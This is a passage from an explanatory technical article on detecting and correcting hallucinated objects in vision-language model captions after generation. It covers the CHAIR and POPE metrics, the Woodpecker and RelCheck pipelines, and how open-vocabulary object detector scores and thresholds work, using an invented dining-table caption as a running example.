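# Detecting and Correcting Hallucinated Objects in Generated Captions After Generation

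## What object hallucination is and what a correction pipeline does

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text. One of its most common uses is captioning, which means describing an image in a sentence or a paragraph. The captions are usually fluent, but some contain object hallucinations, which are mentions of objects that are not in the image. Correction after generation means checking the objects named in a finished caption against the image and rewriting the parts that fail the check.

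Take an invented caption:

> A man sits at a table with a sandwich on a napkin, a cup, a spoon and a fork; a handbag hangs on a chair.

The image contains every object the caption names except the fork and the handbag. The generator is the VLM that wrote the caption. A mention is a single naming of an object, and it is the unit that a correction system checks. This caption has nine mentions, seven of real objects and two of hallucinated ones. A checker is any model that judges whether the image supports a mention or claim. A reviser is a model that takes a caption, with or without the image, and writes a corrected one.

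Hallucinated objects tend to be plausible ones. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) describe a real case in which a captioning model added a fork to a plate of food with broccoli. They compared this error with the predictions of two other models. The model given only the image predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the model given only the preceding words predicted fork, spoon and bowl. The fork therefore seems to come more from learned word patterns than from misreading the image. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found a similar tendency in four VLMs using COCO, a large public collection of photographs with labelled objects. On average, about half of the hallucinated objects in an image were among the ten most common objects in the collection. In photographs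 with a dining table, more than half of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

Someone who cannot see the photograph is unlikely to catch this kind of error. *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a visually impaired person whose assistant wrongly reports that the medicine they want is in front of them.

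Papers define object hallucination slightly differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes objects that are definitely absent from objects whose presence cannot be determined from the image. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) also counts the omission of essential features as hallucination. Omission is better treated separately, because a system could remove every hallucination by deleting most of the caption. Coverage measures it as the share of objects in the image that the caption mentions. Captions can also describe real objects incorrectly. *RelCheck* (Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos, 2026) distinguishes attribute errors, such as a wrong colour, from relation errors, such as placing a cat on a table when it is underneath. Several correction systems also handle these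 errors, but an object's presence is the simplest thing to check.

### What "after generation" means

Developers can try to reduce hallucination by retraining the generator on better data or on human preferences, by changing how it picks each next word during generation, or by correcting its finished output. *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) sorts rival methods in much the same way, into training, generation adjustment and post-hoc correction. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward* (2026) uses "post-hoc" more broadly, to include contrastive decoding, which adjusts the generator's word probabilities during generation. "After generation" is narrower and means correcting the text of a complete caption without changing the generator's weights.

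Patil and colleagues write the correction as a function:

$$\hat{y} = f_{\text{correct}}(y, \mathrm{KB}(I))$$

Here $y$ is the generator's text, $I$ is the image, $\mathrm{KB}(I)$ is a "knowledge base" of evidence that the checkers extract from the image, $f_{\text{correct}}$ is the reviser, and $\hat{y}$ is the corrected text. The correction depends on the generator only through $y$, so it can follow any generator, including a commercial one whose weights are private.

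Some systems that check finished captions still need information from the model that generated them. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026) point out in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning* that *MetaToken* (2024) judges each object in a caption partly from the probabilities the generator assigned to its words. Their own system needs only the image and the caption.

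One reason to leave the generator alone is that good fine-tuning examples take a great deal of expert labour to collect, as Zhou and colleagues point out. Ren and colleagues argue that a generator's confidence in a word does not establish that the object is there, and that redistributing information inside the generator may preserve the bias that caused the error. A separate vision model provides evidence from outside the generator, but it also adds delay. Wu, Zhang and Song (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Neglect*, say such workflows need three to five model calls in sequence for each sample.

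### Choosing, judging and repairing

A correction system has to choose which mentions to check, judge each one against the image, and repair the text.

Choosing which objects to check is nearly trivial for the invented caption. A system can prompt a language model to list the objects, or it can match the caption against a fixed vocabulary, as Ren and colleagues do. This choice limits what the system can fix. If "napkin" is missing from the vocabulary, no later step will check the napkin.

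Researchers have used several kinds of checker to judge captions against the image. An open-vocabulary object detector takes a word or phrase and returns scored boxes where it may appear in the image. If the image has no fork, the detector should return no boxes for "fork", or only boxes with low scores. A visual question answering (VQA) model answers questions about an image, such as whether there is a fork on the table. A hallucination detector is trained to mark which words or claims in a caption are unsupported by the image.

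Repairing a caption can take more than deleting the hallucinated object. A reviser can delete the fork and leave "a cup and a spoon", but the handbag is the subject of its clause, and the caption mentions the chair only because the handbag hangs on it. Deleting the whole clause would also remove the real chair, so a more careful reviser writes "there is a chair". *HaloProbe* (2026) separates judging from repair. It puts a dollar sign before each object that it judges hallucinated, then prompts GPT-5 to remove the marked objects and make only minimal changes where the deletion leaves an awkward phrase.

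Existing systems fall into three families, according to how they divide this work among models. The first trains a reviser end to end. Zhou and colleagues trained LURE on pairs of corrupted and correct captions, and this single model both reconsiders doubtful objects and writes the new text. The second family builds pipelines of ready-made checkers and trains nothing. *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known example, combines an object detector, a VQA model and a language model. The third concentrates training on the hallucination detector. Basak and colleagues fine-tuned small VLMs to list the unsupported words in captions of aerial photographs, and a separate model edits the caption from that list.

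Mistakes are easier to trace when a correction pipeline checks the caption and rewrites it in separate steps. If the checker records a verdict on each object mention, a person can see whether the check or the rewrite went wrong, whereas a reviser trained end to end outputs only the new caption.

### The four outcomes of a check

A checker can be right or wrong about a real object or a hallucinated one, so each check has four possible outcomes. Suppose a checker rejects the spoon and the handbag in the invented caption and accepts everything else.

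| | Checker accepts the mention | Checker rejects the mention |
|---|---|---|
| Object is in the image | Real object kept (the cup) | Real object removed (the spoon) |
| Object is not in the image | Hallucination kept (the fork) | Hallucination removed (the handbag) |

A checker's confirmation rate is the share of mentions of real objects that it accepts, here six of seven, or 86%. Its false confirmation rate is the share of hallucinated mentions that it accepts, here one of two, or 50%. If the checker returns a score, a stricter threshold lowers the false confirmation rate but tends to lower the confirmation rate too.

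A false removal is the deletion of a mention of an object that is in the image, as happened with the spoon. If the reviser deleted the chair along with the handbag, that would also be a false removal, even though the checker had accepted the chair. False removals can therefore arise in the repair as well as in the check.

If the reviser follows the verdicts, the new caption reads, "A man sits at a table with a sandwich on a napkin, a cup and a fork; there is a chair." It is as fluent as the old one, and a reader cannot tell from the wording that the fork is imaginary or that a spoon has been left out. Ren and colleagues warn that a VQA model used as the checker may itself hallucinate, and that an object detector's score is not the probability that the object is present. How far to trust a corrected caption depends on how often each of these errors happens.

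### CHAIR

The usual measure of hallucination in captions is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced. It comes in two forms, one counted over mentions and one over captions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}$$

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

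Lower scores are better for both. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) interprets CHAIRi as the probability that an object mentioned in a generated caption is a hallucination.

To calculate the hallucination rate, a program splits the caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and maps each word to a COCO category through a list of synonyms, which Rohrbach and colleagues based on the list in *Neural Baby Talk* (2018). In that list, "man" belongs to the category person and "table" to dining table. Compounds need special handling so that a hot dog does not also count as a dog. The program then looks for each category in COCO's object labels and in the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. Rohrbach and colleagues found that they needed both, because using only one counted some real objects as hallucinated and raised the measured rate. The labels cover dining tables but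 not coffee tables or side tables, which people also call tables, and human captions leave out many visible objects.

CHAIR counts only 80 kinds of object. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) lists 91 categories, but the 2014 release omitted 11 of them, including hats, mirrors and doors, and CHAIR uses the remaining 80. Eight of the nine mentions in the invented caption fall in those categories (man, table, sandwich, cup, spoon, fork, handbag and chair), and the ninth, napkin, does not. Two of the eight are hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 2/8, or 25%. The score would be the same if the generator had also made up the napkin, because CHAIR doesn't count napkins.

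After the imperfect correction above, six countable mentions remain, and one of them, the fork, is hallucinated. CHAIRi falls to 1/6, or 17%, even though the correction also removed a correct mention of a spoon. CHAIRs doesn't change, because the caption still contains a hallucinated object.

The two forms can differ widely on real data. Ren and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM often used as a test case, describe 500 COCO images. Before any correction, 13.8% of its object mentions were hallucinated, but 49.4% of its descriptions contained at least one hallucination. The second figure is higher because a long description mentions many objects, any of which may be hallucinated.

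### POPE

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li and colleagues introduced, does without captions. It puts yes-or-no questions to a VLM, in the form "Is there a chair in the image?", and asks about present and absent objects in equal number. The questions about present objects come from the image's annotations. For the absent objects there are three methods of selection, each of which makes its own version of the test:

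- Random sampling picks any objects that are not in the image.
- Popular sampling picks the objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset but missing from this image.
- Adversarial sampling ranks objects by how often they occur together with the objects that are in the image, and picks the highest-ranked ones that are missing.

For the photograph with the invented caption, random sampling might produce a question about a giraffe, popular sampling one about a car, and adversarial sampling one about a fork.

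Li and colleagues used 500 COCO images with six questions each, three about present objects and three about absent ones, for a total of 3,000 questions per version. The benchmark has since grown to three datasets and 27,000 questions, according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025). Researchers report accuracy, precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right), recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes") and F1, which combines precision and recall. They often add the share of "yes" answers, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" can have high recall and still be inaccurate. The original LLaVA answered "yes" to at least 95% of the questions in every version. Its recall was almost perfect, but its accuracy was between 51% and 54%, barely better than guessing. InstructBLIP, the strongest model tested, fell from 88.7% accuracy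 with random sampling to 81.4% with popular and 74.4% with adversarial sampling, as one would expect if VLMs hallucinate objects that usually appear together.

Li and colleagues tested how closely a model's yes-or-no answers about objects agree with the objects it mentions in captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 objects, and only five of those appeared in its captions. Of the 1,034 objects its captions mentioned, 961 got a "yes". InstructBLIP's answers and captions agreed completely. These were the two models with a reasonable balance of yes and no answers, so the result does not carry over to a model that answers "yes" to nearly everything.

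### From 2018 to 2026

Research on object hallucination began with measuring it. When Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the CHAIR metric in 2018, they found hallucinated objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions on their main test set, depending on the model. VLMs built on large language models wrote longer and more detailed captions, but most did not hallucinate less. In 2023, Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for short captions and found a hallucinated object in 32.7% of them, compared with 13.0% for OSCAR, an older and smaller captioning model.

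The first correction systems for VLMs, LURE and Woodpecker, both appeared in October 2023, so it is hard to say which came first. Yin and colleagues, who built Woodpecker, believed they were the first to correct visual hallucinations instead of trying to prevent them. MetaToken followed in 2024 with a trained hallucination detector, and all three approaches remain in use. In 2026, Patil and colleagues extended Woodpecker's design to relations between objects, Ren and colleagues reworked the check with an object detector, and Basak and colleagues applied trained hallucination detectors to aerial photographs.

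Researchers have updated correctors faster than the generators they test them on. Patil and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to correct the output of LLaVA v1, a model from 2023, and LLaVA-1.5 is still a standard test model. Many published hallucination rates were therefore measured on generators much weaker than the best VLMs of 2026.

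## A complete pipeline step by step: Woodpecker

Woodpecker (Yin et al.) uses GPT-3.5, a text-only language model, to list the objects mentioned in a caption and later to rewrite the caption. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary object detector, and BLIP-2, a VQA model, process the image. The pipeline has five stages, and a person can read what each one passes to the next.

| Stage | Who or what does it | Output |
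|---|---|---|
| Key concept extraction | GPT-3.5 | List of object names |
| Question formulation | Fixed template and GPT-3.5 | Questions about the objects |
| Visual knowledge validation | Grounding DINO and BLIP-2 | Boxes, counts and short answers |
| Visual claim generation | Templates and a question-to-claim model | Statements about the image |
| Hallucination correction | GPT-3.5 | New caption with boxes |

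### The invented caption in five stages

The fork and the handbag in the invented caption of the man at the table are hallucinated. The steps below show how Woodpecker might handle this caption. The prompts and templates are the published ones, but the model outputs are made up.

Key concept extraction gives GPT-3.5 the caption without the image. GPT-3.5 returns the names of the objects in the singular, on one line:

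> man. table. sandwich. napkin. cup. spoon. fork. handbag. chair

Question formulation then produces questions about objects and their attributes. The object questions come from a template, such as "Is there any fork in the image? How many are there?" GPT-3.5 writes the attribute questions from the caption and the list. In the prompt, Yin and colleagues ask for simple questions that can be answered by looking at the image, preferably about one object at a time. They rule out questions about existence or number because the template already covers those. GPT-3.5 might write "What is the man doing?" and "Where is the handbag?", each followed by the names of the objects involved. Yin and colleagues also tell GPT-3.5 not to assume that the caption is true, but they ask for "where" questions, and "Where is the handbag?" assumes that there is a handbag.

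In the validation stage, Grounding DINO searches the image for each name on the list. The number of boxes that pass its default score thresholds determines whether an object is present and how many there are. BLIP-2 answers the attribute questions. Yin and colleagues chose a VQA model for this because it tends to give shorter answers with fewer hallucinations than a general-purpose VLM. Suppose Grounding DINO correctly finds no handbag but mistakes the spoon for a fork, so the search for "fork" returns a box around the spoon and the search for "spoon" returns nothing.

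Claim generation turns these results into statements. Templates produce "There is no handbag", "There is no spoon", and a claim that there is one fork. A question-to-claim model merges each attribute question with its answer, so "What is the man doing?" and "sitting" become "The man is sitting." The claims form a knowledge base of object counts with bounding boxes, facts about single objects, and facts involving several objects or the background.

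For the correction, GPT-3.5 receives the caption and the claims, again without the image, so it cannot discover that the claim about the fork is wrong. Yin and colleagues instruct it to change as little as possible, to make the numbers in the text match the counts, and to put a box after each object that it mentions. With all the boxes but one left out, the result might be:

> A man sits at a table with a sandwich on a napkin, a cup and a fork([0.58, 0.66, 0.64, 0.81]); there is a chair.

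The four numbers give the left, top, right and bottom edges of the box as fractions of the image's width and height. Anyone who looks at that part of the photograph will see a spoon and can catch the mistake. The false removal is harder to catch because the missing spoon has no box in the new caption, so a reader would have to go back to the claims to find it. The boxes also don't help readers who cannot see the photograph.

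Yin and colleagues give an example in which the generator described an elephant walking on dirt ground with a blue bag and one tire nearby. The corrected caption correctly mentions two tires, each with a bounding box. But GPT-3.5 also added "In this snapshot" and split the sentence in two, despite the instruction to make minimal changes. The prompt allows some of this freedom because GPT-3.5 is also instructed to use the claims to "correct or enrich" the text. A false claim can therefore add a new error to a caption as well as remove something true.

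### What the first stage leaves out

Grounding DINO searches only for the listed objects, and GPT-3.5 may generate attribute questions only about them, so a hallucinated object that is not on the list stays in the caption.

Woodpecker's extraction prompt leaves some objects out by design. Yin and colleagues ask GPT-3.5 to summarise common objects as general categories, merge similar ones and avoid repeats. Presumably this keeps the list short and the names easy for an object detector. But GPT-3.5 could follow the instruction by merging the spoon and the fork into "cutlery". Grounding DINO would then find the spoon, the knowledge base would record one piece of cutlery, and the fork would probably stay in the caption. GPT-3.5 could only catch the error by noticing that there are two pieces of cutlery in the caption but only one in the claim.

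The prompt also restricts the list to objects that the caption describes with certainty. If the generator had written "what may be a handbag hangs on a chair", Woodpecker would not check the handbag. This rule is common. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) extracts objects with the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and its prompt also excludes objects described with words such as "possibly". There is some reason to skip hedged statements, since they are not exactly false. But the reader is still told about a handbag that isn't there, and if a generator hedges often, many of the objects it mentions would go unchecked.

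The main alternative to a language model is a fixed list of categories and synonyms, like the one Rohrbach and colleagues use in CHAIR. Matching against a list is fast and gives the same result every time. It also distinguishes the spoon from the fork, because they are separate COCO categories. But the napkin is not on CHAIR's list, so a correction system that used the list would miss a hallucinated napkin.

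Word matching also picks up objects that the caption never mentions. Wang and Lai (2026), in *CLOSE*, identified three common mistakes in CHAIR's counts:

- The program reads the colour orange as the fruit.
- It reduces verb forms such as "seated" and "tied" to "seat" and "tie", and counts them as objects.
- It counts the dog in "no dog" as a mention of a dog.

How often CHAIR makes these mistakes depends on the generator. They made up only nine of the 431 hallucinations it counted for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but 127 of 440, or 29%, for the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Qwen3-VL-8B's captions are more than three times as long, so they contain more colours, verbs and negations that CHAIR can misread. Wang and Lai's system, which checks objects while the generator is writing, reduced the count for Qwen3-VL-8B to 137 at its strictest setting, but 123 of those were extraction errors by CHAIR.

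In a correction pipeline, these mistakes could damage a good caption. Suppose the caption correctly describes the man's napkin as orange. The list returns "orange", the object detector finds no fruit, and the reviser receives the claim "There is no orange". A language model might ignore the claim, but a program that deletes rejected words would remove the colour. Extracting the negated dog is less harmful, because "There is no dog" agrees with the caption.

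*ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to extract open-ended noun phrases, without a fixed list or general categories. ALOHa is a metric that compares the objects in a caption with those in reference captions and object detections, but a correction system could use the same extraction. Petryk and colleagues prompt the model to list all the visible objects with their adjectives, and to exclude things like light, sound and emotions. The model adds "(possibly)" to objects described as uncertain in the caption, and keeps alternatives such as "fork or knife" on one line. For a caption about flowers in a kitchen, the expected list includes "pink rose", "tulip-shaped vase" and "wooden kitchen counter".

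The napkin is also on this list. The table shows what each method would probably do with it and with a few variations on the invented caption.

| Words in the caption | Woodpecker's prompt | COCO categories and synonyms | ALOHa's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a napkin" | napkin | nothing | napkin |
| "an orange napkin" | napkin | orange (the fruit) | orange napkin |
| "a spoon and a fork" | spoon and fork, or one merged category | spoon and fork | spoon and fork |
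| "possibly a handbag" | nothing | handbag | handbag (possibly) |

Petryk and colleagues checked the extraction by hand. GPT-3.5 found 98.63% of the objects in the captions, and 2.97% of the objects it listed were not in the caption. If it misses each object independently 1.37% of the time, about one in eight captions with nine objects will contain at least one object that no later stage checks. They measured this on human-written reference captions from COCO, which are usually short, so the miss rate may be higher for the long paragraphs that VLMs produce. Yin and colleagues report no comparable figure for Woodpecker's prompt.

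Whether open extraction finds more hallucinations depends on the kind of objects in the images. Petryk and colleagues tested how often ALOHa and CHAIR correctly identified a hallucinated object in captions known to contain hallucinations. On HAT, their own set of hand-labelled COCO captions, ALOHa succeeded in 20.3% of cases and CHAIR in 6.7%. Both numbers are low partly because HAT also includes wrong verbs and relations. On captions with objects beyond the COCO categories, ALOHa reached 45.2% and CHAIR 14.4%. But on FOIL, a dataset made by swapping one COCO object for another, CHAIR reached 79.0% and ALOHa 40.0%. Every inserted error in FOIL is an object on CHAIR's list, so exact matching works very well. The results also depend on how ALOHa compares objects, so they do not isolate the effect of extraction.

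For correcting captions, ALOHa's prompt looks like the better starting point, because it tells the model to list everything and to mark hedged objects instead of dropping them. The adjectives in its lists need some care. If the napkin is real but white, a search for "orange napkin" tests for both the object and its colour, and a rejection could lead the reviser to delete the napkin. A grammar parser can reduce the phrase to "napkin" for the presence check, as Petryk and colleagues do with their reference captions, and a VQA model can check the colour. They also warn that a language model may return slightly different lists on different runs, unlike a fixed list.

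### Testing Woodpecker on MME

Yin and colleagues' most informative test uses MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. They took the parts that cover existence, count, position and colour. Each part has 30 images with two questions per image, one whose correct answer is "yes" and one whose correct answer is "no". The score adds two percentages:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times (\text{accuracy} + \text{accuracy}^{+})$$

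Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and accuracy+ is the share of images for which both answers are correct. The maximum score is 200 for each part and 800 in total. A model that always answers "yes" scores 50 on each part, because it gets half the questions right but never answers both questions about an image correctly.

The table gives the scores of four generators before and after correction by Woodpecker.

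| Generator | Existence | Count | Position | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 195.0 → 195.0 | 95.0 → 160.0 | 53.3 → 55.0 | 78.3 → 155.0 | 421.7 → 565.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 100.0 → 183.3 | 61.7 → 163.3 | 53.3 → 60.0 | 65.0 → 121.7 | 280.0 → 528.3 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 101.7 → 200.0 | 73.3 → 131.7 | 58.3 → 78.3 | 66.7 → 145.0 | 300.0 → 555.0 |
| Otter | 185.0 → 195.0 | 95.0 → 160.0 | 50.0 → 51.7 | 118.3 → 165.0 | 448.3 → 571.7 |

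Correction narrowed the gap between the best and worst generators from 168 points to 43. Woodpecker seems mostly to replace the generator's answers with those of its own checkers, so weak generators gain more than strong ones. LLaVA gained nothing on existence, where it was already close to the maximum.

Performance on position barely improved for three of the four generators. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because BLIP-2 is weak at judging positions and GPT-3.5 may not be able to tell from box coordinates which of two objects is on the left.

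MME tests the later stages more than the first, extraction, because each question already names the object to check. Extraction is harder for a caption with nine mentions and no accompanying question. Some generators answered only "Yes" or "No", which gave Woodpecker no sentence to correct, so Yin and colleagues expanded the answer into a statement such as "Yes, there is a dog in the image" and also gave GPT-3.5 the question.

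#### The model that always answers "Yes"

Yin and colleagues tested which checker produces the gains by replacing the generator with a dummy that answers "Yes" to everything. They then corrected its answers with only the object detector, with only the VQA model, and with both.

The object detector produced most of the improvement on existence and count, the VQA model produced the improvement on colour, and the full system combined the two gains. This is expected given how Woodpecker assigns questions to its checkers, but it confirms that GPT-3.5 uses both kinds of evidence. It also means that correcting object hallucinations, the errors that matter most here, depends almost entirely on Grounding DINO.

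With the full system, 79.2% of the dummy's answers ended up correct, compared with the 50% that it gets right by always answering "Yes". Yin and colleagues divide all the answers into three groups:

- Accuracy is the share of answers that are right after correction, either because the system kept a right answer or because it fixed a wrong one.
- Omission is the share of answers that were wrong and that the system failed to fix.
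- Miscorrection is the share of answers that were right until the system changed them.

Omission and miscorrection together account for the remaining 20.8% of answers. Yin and colleagues describe both rates as relatively low.

On the existence questions, an omission corresponds to the fork that stays in the invented caption, and a miscorrection to the spoon that disappears. The balance between them matters more for captions than for MME. Half of the dummy's answers on MME are wrong, but most objects mentioned in a typical caption are real, so the system has fewer errors to fix and more correct mentions to spoil. A system that miscorrects one right answer in ten could score well on MME and still remove more real objects than hallucinated ones from the captions of a fairly reliable generator. The 79.2% also combines all four parts of the benchmark, so it is probably too low for existence and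 too high for position.

### RelCheck: more evidence or a better reviser?

If the checkers limit Woodpecker's performance, adding evidence should help more than using a better language model to rewrite the text. Patil and colleagues tested both changes with RelCheck, which keeps Woodpecker's first four stages and adds two sources of evidence about how objects relate.

One source is a scene graph, a set of triples in the form (subject, relation, object). The model RelTR produces these triples from the image without using the caption. In one example, the generator wrote that a cat was holding a hat. An object detector would confirm the cat and the hat, and a VQA model could confirm the hat's colour, but neither would check whether the cat was holding the hat. RelTR returned the triple (cat, wearing, hat) with a confidence of 0.82, and the reviser changed "holding" to "wearing".

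The other source is simple geometry on Grounding DINO's boxes. If $c_x$ and $c_y$ are the coordinates of the centre of a box, measured from the top left corner of the image, the two main rules are:

$$\text{left-of}(B_1, B_2): \; c_{x,1} < c_{x,2} - T$$

$$\text{above}(B_1, B_2): \; c_{y,1} < c_{y,2} - T$$

The margin $T$, set at 0.08, prevents the system from making a claim about two objects that are almost level. A third rule covers a box that lies inside another, with a tolerance of 5%. When the generator answered that a car was to the left of a fire hydrant, the box centres showed the opposite, and RelCheck changed the answer to "No". The Woodpecker-style system had no evidence about the relation and did not correct the error.

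More evidence also creates more chances for conflict. In the prompt, Patil and colleagues rank the sources from most to least reliable: counts, attributes, scene-graph triples and geometry. The reviser must ignore geometry for relations such as "in front of" and "behind", because two-dimensional boxes don't record depth. It labels each edit with the evidence for it, so a person can trace the change.

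RelCheck returns the original text if a correction changes fewer than 3 or more than 50 characters. The upper limit blocks wholesale rewrites, which might introduce new hallucinations. It suits the short answers in MME, but a long caption with several hallucinations could need more than 50 characters of changes, and RelCheck would then return it uncorrected.

#### What the new evidence added

Patil and colleagues used LLaVA v1 13B as the generator and compared its uncorrected answers with those corrected by RelCheck and by a Woodpecker-style baseline. The baseline keeps Woodpecker's Grounding DINO but replaces GPT-3.5 and BLIP-2 with GPT-5.4-mini.

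| MME part | Uncorrected | Woodpecker-style baseline | RelCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 130.0 | 185.0 | 195.0 |
| Count | 58.3 | 146.7 | 146.7 |
| Position | 50.0 | 103.3 | 135.0 |
| Colour | 55.0 | 150.0 | 153.3 |
| Total | 293.3 | 585.0 | 630.0 |

RelCheck gained most on position, as intended. Geometry produced evidence for 52 of the 60 position questions and for only 5 of the other 180. The count scores are identical because both systems take their counts from Grounding DINO and RelCheck adds no information about number.

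Converted back into questions, RelCheck's 45-point lead in total score is only seven more right answers out of 240, 200 against the baseline's 193. The lead in points is large because MME's scoring can add as much as five points for one extra right answer if it also completes a pair. The two systems disagreed on 35 questions, and RelCheck was right on 21 of them and the baseline on 14. McNemar's test, which compares two systems using only the questions on which they disagree, gives a p-value of about 0.3 for that split, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

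#### What the stronger reviser added

RelCheck's reviser is GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to high, a stronger model than the baseline's GPT-5.4-mini. To separate this upgrade from the new evidence, Patil and colleagues ran the stronger reviser with only the Woodpecker-style claims. It scored 580, against 585 for the baseline (p = 0.45). They then added the evidence one source at a time:

| Reviser | Evidence | Position | Total |
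|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Claims (the baseline) | 103.3 | 585.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claims | 105.0 | 580.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claims and geometry | 121.7 | 618.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Claims, geometry and scene graph | 135.0 | 630.0 |

The improvement from claims alone to all three kinds of evidence was statistically significant (p = 0.025). This suggests that quality depends mainly on what the checkers can find out about the image, and that a better reviser cannot make up for missing evidence. A reviser that cannot see the image can only know that the car is to the right of the hydrant if the checkers provide that information. The results for Woodpecker's four generators are consistent with this, since their scores became more similar once they shared the same checkers.

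In the ablation, adding geometry raised the total by 38.3 points, but position accounts for only 16.7 of them. Count did not change, so the other 21.6 points must come from existence and colour, where geometry produced evidence for only five questions. Correcting all five and completing a pair each time would have added at most 25 points. Some of the gain probably comes from variation in the reviser's answers, so the contribution of each source is less certain than it appears in the table.

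Both revisers are far more capable than the GPT-3.5 of 2023, so the test shows only that going from one good model to a better one made no measurable difference, not that the language model doesn't matter. Correcting a yes-or-no answer is also much easier than removing a handbag from a sentence while keeping the chair. The reviser did cause errors in the eight position questions that RelCheck lost to the baseline, where the geometry was right but GPT-5.4 failed to apply it because other evidence conflicted.

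Patil and colleagues tested only one generator, from 2023, on 240 questions, in work centered on a master's project at San José State University. They name the dependence on Grounding DINO as the main limitation. If Grounding DINO misses an object, the system gets no geometry or VQA answers about it. The scene graph may still include the object, because RelTR works directly from the image.

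## Checking objects with an open-vocabulary object detector

Woodpecker and RelCheck rely on Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary object detector, to decide whether an object is present. This kind of detector compares parts of the image with any words it receives, so it can search for a napkin even if "napkin" was never one of its training categories, whereas a conventional detector can find only a fixed set of categories.

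### From a word to a scored box

OWL-ViT, introduced in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* (2022), is a fairly simple example. It builds on an image encoder and a text encoder whose training gives an image and its caption similar vectors. The image encoder divides the photograph into patches and computes a vector for each. Encoders of this kind normally pool the patches into one vector for the whole image, but OWL-ViT keeps them separate. From each patch it predicts a box and a class embedding, a vector that describes what the box contains. The text encoder turns the word "fork" into a vector too. As *Video OWL-ViT* (2023) explains, the score comes from the inner product of the two vectors, which is larger when they are more alike:

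$$s_i = \sigma(a\,(e_i \cdot t) + b)$$

Here $e_i$ is the class embedding of patch $i$, $t$ is the vector for the word, $a$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1.

OWL-ViT combines the word and the image only in this last step, whereas *Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) combines them much earlier. It first uses attention to adjust the image features to the words and the word features to the image. It then compares the image features, usually more than 10,000 of them, with each piece of the text and keeps the 900 with the strongest match to any piece. Each of these is a candidate object, and six more layers refine its box. The final score is again a dot product, this time between the candidate and each piece of the text.

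Grounding DINO produces 900 candidate boxes whether or not there is a fork in the photograph. When the task is to find one described object, Liu and colleagues take the box with the highest score. That works if the object is known to be there, but a caption checker must also test whether the best box is good enough.

### Why the score is not a probability

A score of 0.41 for "fork" means that some region matched the word fairly well, not that there is a 41% chance of a fork in the image.

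An object detector's scores need not match how often the objects are really there, partly because of how researchers evaluate detectors. The standard measure, average precision, depends on the order in which the scores rank the boxes. Squaring every score would change a 0.5 to 0.25 but leave average precision the same. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, their paper on a newer model from Meta, point out that average precision ignores calibration, meaning whether things with a score of 0.4 are really there 40% of the time. Training doesn't guarantee calibration either, since OWL-ViT and Grounding DINO both use focal loss, which gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right.

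The detector also scores each box separately, but checking a caption requires deciding whether the object appears anywhere in the image. Suppose each of 900 boxes had a 0.1% chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold. If the boxes were independent, the chance of at least one false detection would be $1 - 0.999^{900}$, or 59%. Real boxes overlap and are far from independent, so 59% is too high, but the highest of many scores is still weaker evidence than it looks. Ren and colleagues add that the score changes with the wording of the query, and that background textures or neighbouring objects can produce a high score by themselves.

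### Setting the threshold

A correction system must decide whether an object is present, so it compares the detector's score with a threshold. Grounding DINO uses two thresholds. According to the usage notes on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, it keeps a box if the box's best match with any word scores above the box threshold, then uses the text threshold to choose which words label the box. Patil and colleagues set the box and text thresholds at 0.35 and 0.25 in RelCheck, while an example in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* uses 0.4 and 0.3. A box with a score of 0.37 would count as an object under the first settings but not the second.

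The text threshold matters when a system searches for several objects at once. Suppose the query contains "spoon" and "fork", and the box around the real spoon scores 0.38 for "spoon" and 0.28 for "fork". With RelCheck's thresholds, the box is labeled with both words, which could confirm the hallucinated fork. A text threshold of 0.3 would leave only "spoon". Searching for each object separately avoids the double label, but a box returned for "fork" can still pass if its score is high enough.

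The caption of the man at the table illustrates the effect of the box threshold. Suppose the highest scores for its real objects are 0.80 for man, 0.71 for sandwich, 0.64 for table, 0.58 for cup, 0.49 for chair, 0.38 for spoon and 0.31 for napkin. Of the hallucinated objects, the fork gets 0.41 because the spoon resembles a fork, and the handbag gets 0.22.

| Box threshold | Real objects rejected | Hallucinations accepted | Confirmation rate | False confirmation rate |
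|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | none | fork, handbag | 100% | 100% |
| 0.35 | napkin | fork | 86% | 50% |
| 0.40 | napkin, spoon | fork | 71% | 50% |
| 0.45 | napkin, spoon | none | 71% | 0% |

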